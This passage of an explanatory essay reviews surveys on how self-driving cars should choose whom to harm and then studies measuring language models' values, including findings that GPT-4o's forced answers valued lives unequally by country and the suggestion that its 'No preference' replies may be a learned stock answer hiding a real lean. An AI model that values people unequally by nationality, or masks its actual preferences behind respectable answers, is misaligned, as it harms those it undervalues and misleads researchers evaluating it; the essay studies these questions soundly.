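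Gert's definition is strict. In a looser sense, an impartial decision ignores only morally irrelevant differences, so someone who thinks age is relevant could call saving the child impartial too. Paulo and colleagues avoid this sense because people would have to agree on which differences are relevant, and the dispute is about whether age is relevant.

### Which rule did people choose?

To test the rules, Paulo and colleagues recruited 102 people through Prolific in November 2023. Each participant considered three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. In each one, they could have the car kill the first person, kill the second, or follow an impartial rule. Everyone saw each dilemma three times, for 918 choices in all. The rule was inaction in one version, a random choice in another, and alternation in the third. Under alternation, cars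 kill one kind of person in one accident and the other kind in the next.

| Version | Share of choices for the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Rule: inaction | 76.1% |
| Rule: random choice | 67.0% |
| Rule: alternation | 61.1% |
| Dilemma: gender | 89.5% |
| Dilemma: social status | 73.5% |
| Dilemma: age | 41.2% |

The result for gender is close to the 92.6% in Bigman and Gray's study 2. The result for age is 20 points lower than in that study, and the other 58.8% of choices all spared the child. Bigman co-wrote the new article, so it is not an independent check on his earlier work. But he had no obvious reason to want the age result, since it weakens the 2020 claim on the attribute the two sides dispute most.

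With only 102 people, the margin of error for age could be as large as 10 points either way, so the study cannot establish that most people would spare the child. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole 20-point drop.

Paulo and colleagues suspect that the wording affected the results. In 2020 people could ask for equal treatment without saying how the car would provide it. In the new study they had to accept a particular rule, and someone who wanted cars to ignore age but found alternation grotesque might have chosen to save the child instead. The new questions also described a single accident involving two people, whereas the 2020 questions were about a general policy. People may find it easier to ignore age when choosing a policy than to let a particular child die.

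In their statistical model, they assume that changing the rule shifts the odds by the same factor in every dilemma. Under that assumption, a typical participant's estimated chance of choosing the impartial option for age is about 56% when it means inaction, but only about 32% when it means a random choice. So inaction might still have won a narrow majority.

The authors conclude that impartiality is the main preference, because people chose it 68.1% of the time overall. That average depends on which dilemmas they included, and would probably have been higher if they had used fitness instead of age. The significance test they report for the average applies only to the gender dilemma with inaction, the combination most favourable to their conclusion.

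Inaction's popularity is also surprising because its AMCE in the Moral Machine was only 0.06. An effect that small means few users always kept the car on course, unless many others preferred swerving for its own sake. People may accept inaction as a rule when a survey offers it, but not think of it themselves when they see two drawings. The 2025 participants also saw the same dilemma with three different rules and were asked to pay attention to the differences, which may have encouraged them to treat the rules differently.

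### Would people leave the decision to chance?

Two earlier studies had looked at random choice. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara (2021) measured moral outrage in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when it was not a group they favoured. Cars that killed at random caused less outrage.

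De Freitas and Cikara take this as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues reply that people may not like random choice in itself but accept it only because it keeps personal features out of the decision. Their own results fit this reading, since inaction also ignores personal features and more people chose it. But they offered the two rules in separate questions, so nobody had to choose between inaction and a random draw.

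Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested random choice with real money. Students at a German university first earned an average of €8.70 in a tedious computer task. The researchers put them in groups of four and let one member, the decider, choose whose earnings to cancel. The decider could take the money from one person, take it from two others, or let the computer choose between these two outcomes with equal probability. In a second version, the deciders knew that the choice was hypothetical and that everyone would be paid.

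The researchers also asked Americans online about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two.

| Setting | Deciders | Harm one person | Random draw | Harm two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, hypothetical | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Money, real | 50 | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Self-driving car, hypothetical | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 1.8% |

These questions give people a reason to reject random choice, because a draw between one death and two causes 1.5 deaths on average when the car could have caused only one. Almost a third of the Americans still chose the draw. Bodenschatz and colleagues also conclude that people randomize more when the consequences are real, but with about 50 deciders in each version, a difference of 11 points could easily be chance.

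People might also choose a random draw to avoid responsibility. To test this, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the decider who had randomized, and 45.8% to the one who had taken money from a single person. This shows that many people consider a random draw the right thing to do. Bodenschatz and colleagues say it also rules out avoidance as the reason for randomizing, but the raters were not the people who had made the choices, and some of those people may still have wanted to shift the blame to the computer.

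Support for randomizing was higher when neither option was clearly better. The researchers asked 372 Americans about an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two Covid-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. A random draw was chosen by 51.1%, while 32.0% chose the older patient and 16.9% chose the younger one. This case is closer to the dispute about personal features, but the younger patient was also less likely to survive, so some people may have randomized because they could not decide whether age or survival chances mattered more.

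### Which answers should guide policy?

Several philosophers whom Paulo and colleagues cite question whether laypeople's preferences should influence how self-driving cars are programmed at all. A law that let homeless people die first would be unjust even if most voters supported it. But Bodenschatz and colleagues think a democracy should use random draws only if they match people's moral intuitions. Both points can be right, because a survey can help a government choose among defensible rules even though it cannot make an unjust rule just.

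A survey meant to guide government policy has to include the policies a government could adopt. Parliaments can forbid cars to consider personal features, as Germany's has, and a forced choice between saving the young and saving the old leaves that policy out. Forced choices do show whom people favor when they must discriminate, but on age, their preference for the young was never really in doubt.

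The unconstrained answers from 2020 are more useful to a lawmaker, but only for deciding what to forbid. A ban on using age or gender would allow both a car that always stays on course and one that chooses at random, and these cars would kill different people. A large majority for equality could therefore split once the government has to pick a rule.

Age is harder because the answer seems to depend on how concrete the question is. Most people in 2020 supported ignoring age as a general policy, but most choices in the smaller 2025 study went against ignoring age when the question described a child, an elderly person and a specific rule. The concrete answers are probably a better guide to how the public would react to a crash, because people will hear about the child who died and not about the policy, while the general answers better show whether people want the state to rank citizens by age.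 A survey could get closer to the real decision by having a large sample directly compare complete policies, such as "ignore age and stay on course" and "save the younger person".

Bodenschatz and colleagues also argue that even people who want to minimise deaths might accept random draws in very rare dilemmas if this made the public more willing to use cars that prevent many ordinary accidents. They mention Pennsylvania hospitals that allocated the Covid-19 drug remdesivir by lottery, where patients who did not get the drug still supported the system. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, and they did not test whether random draws would win over people who distrust self-driving cars.

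### Do neutral options change what language models answer?

Researchers who study the values of language models must also decide whether to allow a neutral answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes at a time and asked models, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B".

The team asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

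U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, it came to roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Like an AMCE, this exchange rate is easy to misread, because the same preference for one country produces a much larger rate when the number of lives has less effect on the model's answers. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.5. One life in the favoured country is then worth exp(0.5 / a) lives in the other, which is about 2.7 lives if a is 0.5 and about 12 if a is 0.2.

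In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries using rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all the countries scored the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias may come from the test rather than the model. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the ten-to-one figure.

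Mazeika and colleagues counter that their method already registers indifference. They found that when GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whatever "A" stands for. Offered $3,000 or a car, for example, it chose whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split. Across many models, this averaging also made the estimated utilities better at predicting choices the team had held back.

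If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, its exchange rates should have been close to one. They were not, so the forced answers contain a real pattern. But a consistent lean can be very weak, as it was for gender in Bigman and Gray's surveys. Averaging over the order of the options can identify a model that has no lean, but not one that leans slightly and would still treat the countries equally if allowed to.

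The neutral answers are not decisive either. Mazeika and colleagues expected that GPT-4o might deny any preference if asked outright, and "No preference" could be a stock answer learned in training, much as a person might give a respectable answer to a survey. To find out which answers predict behaviour, researchers would have to give a model a task such as allocating medical aid, without asking about the value of lives.

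*When the Top Answer Decides* (October 2026) reports a similar result on a less dramatic question. Six models had to guess a child's gender from phrases written to contain no clue. When they could choose only "girl", "boy" or "non-binary", two of them answered "girl" more than 80% of the time. When "can't tell" was an option, most of the six chose it. The neutral answer was correct here, but it isn't necessarily correct in a moral dilemma.

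Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral answers on 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, which cites Khan and colleagues but neither side of the *Nature* exchange. They first asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In some runs, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

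In the abstract comparisons, the models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The effect on the rankings depended on where the researchers allowed them:

- When they allowed neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons, agreement rose. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
- When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

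The first result suggests that a neutral option can improve a measurement by removing choices that only break ties. The second is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model answers "Depends" in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 are left to rank 16 values, and the order may be mostly noise. In that case, low agreement is weak evidence that the model's values are inconsistent.

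Their two neutral answers also mean different things. "Equal Preference" means that the two values matter equally, while "Depends" means that the choice requires more information. Bigman and Gray's surveys had no equivalent of "Depends", so a respondent who wanted to know more before deciding about age had to pick one of the other answers.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2018 Moral Machine paper, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas: a compromise between the original choices, and a "reframed" option that changed the problem, for example by bringing in another person with a stake in it. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time, whether humans or OpenAI's GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models tested chose them 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The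 human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas may explain part of that gap.
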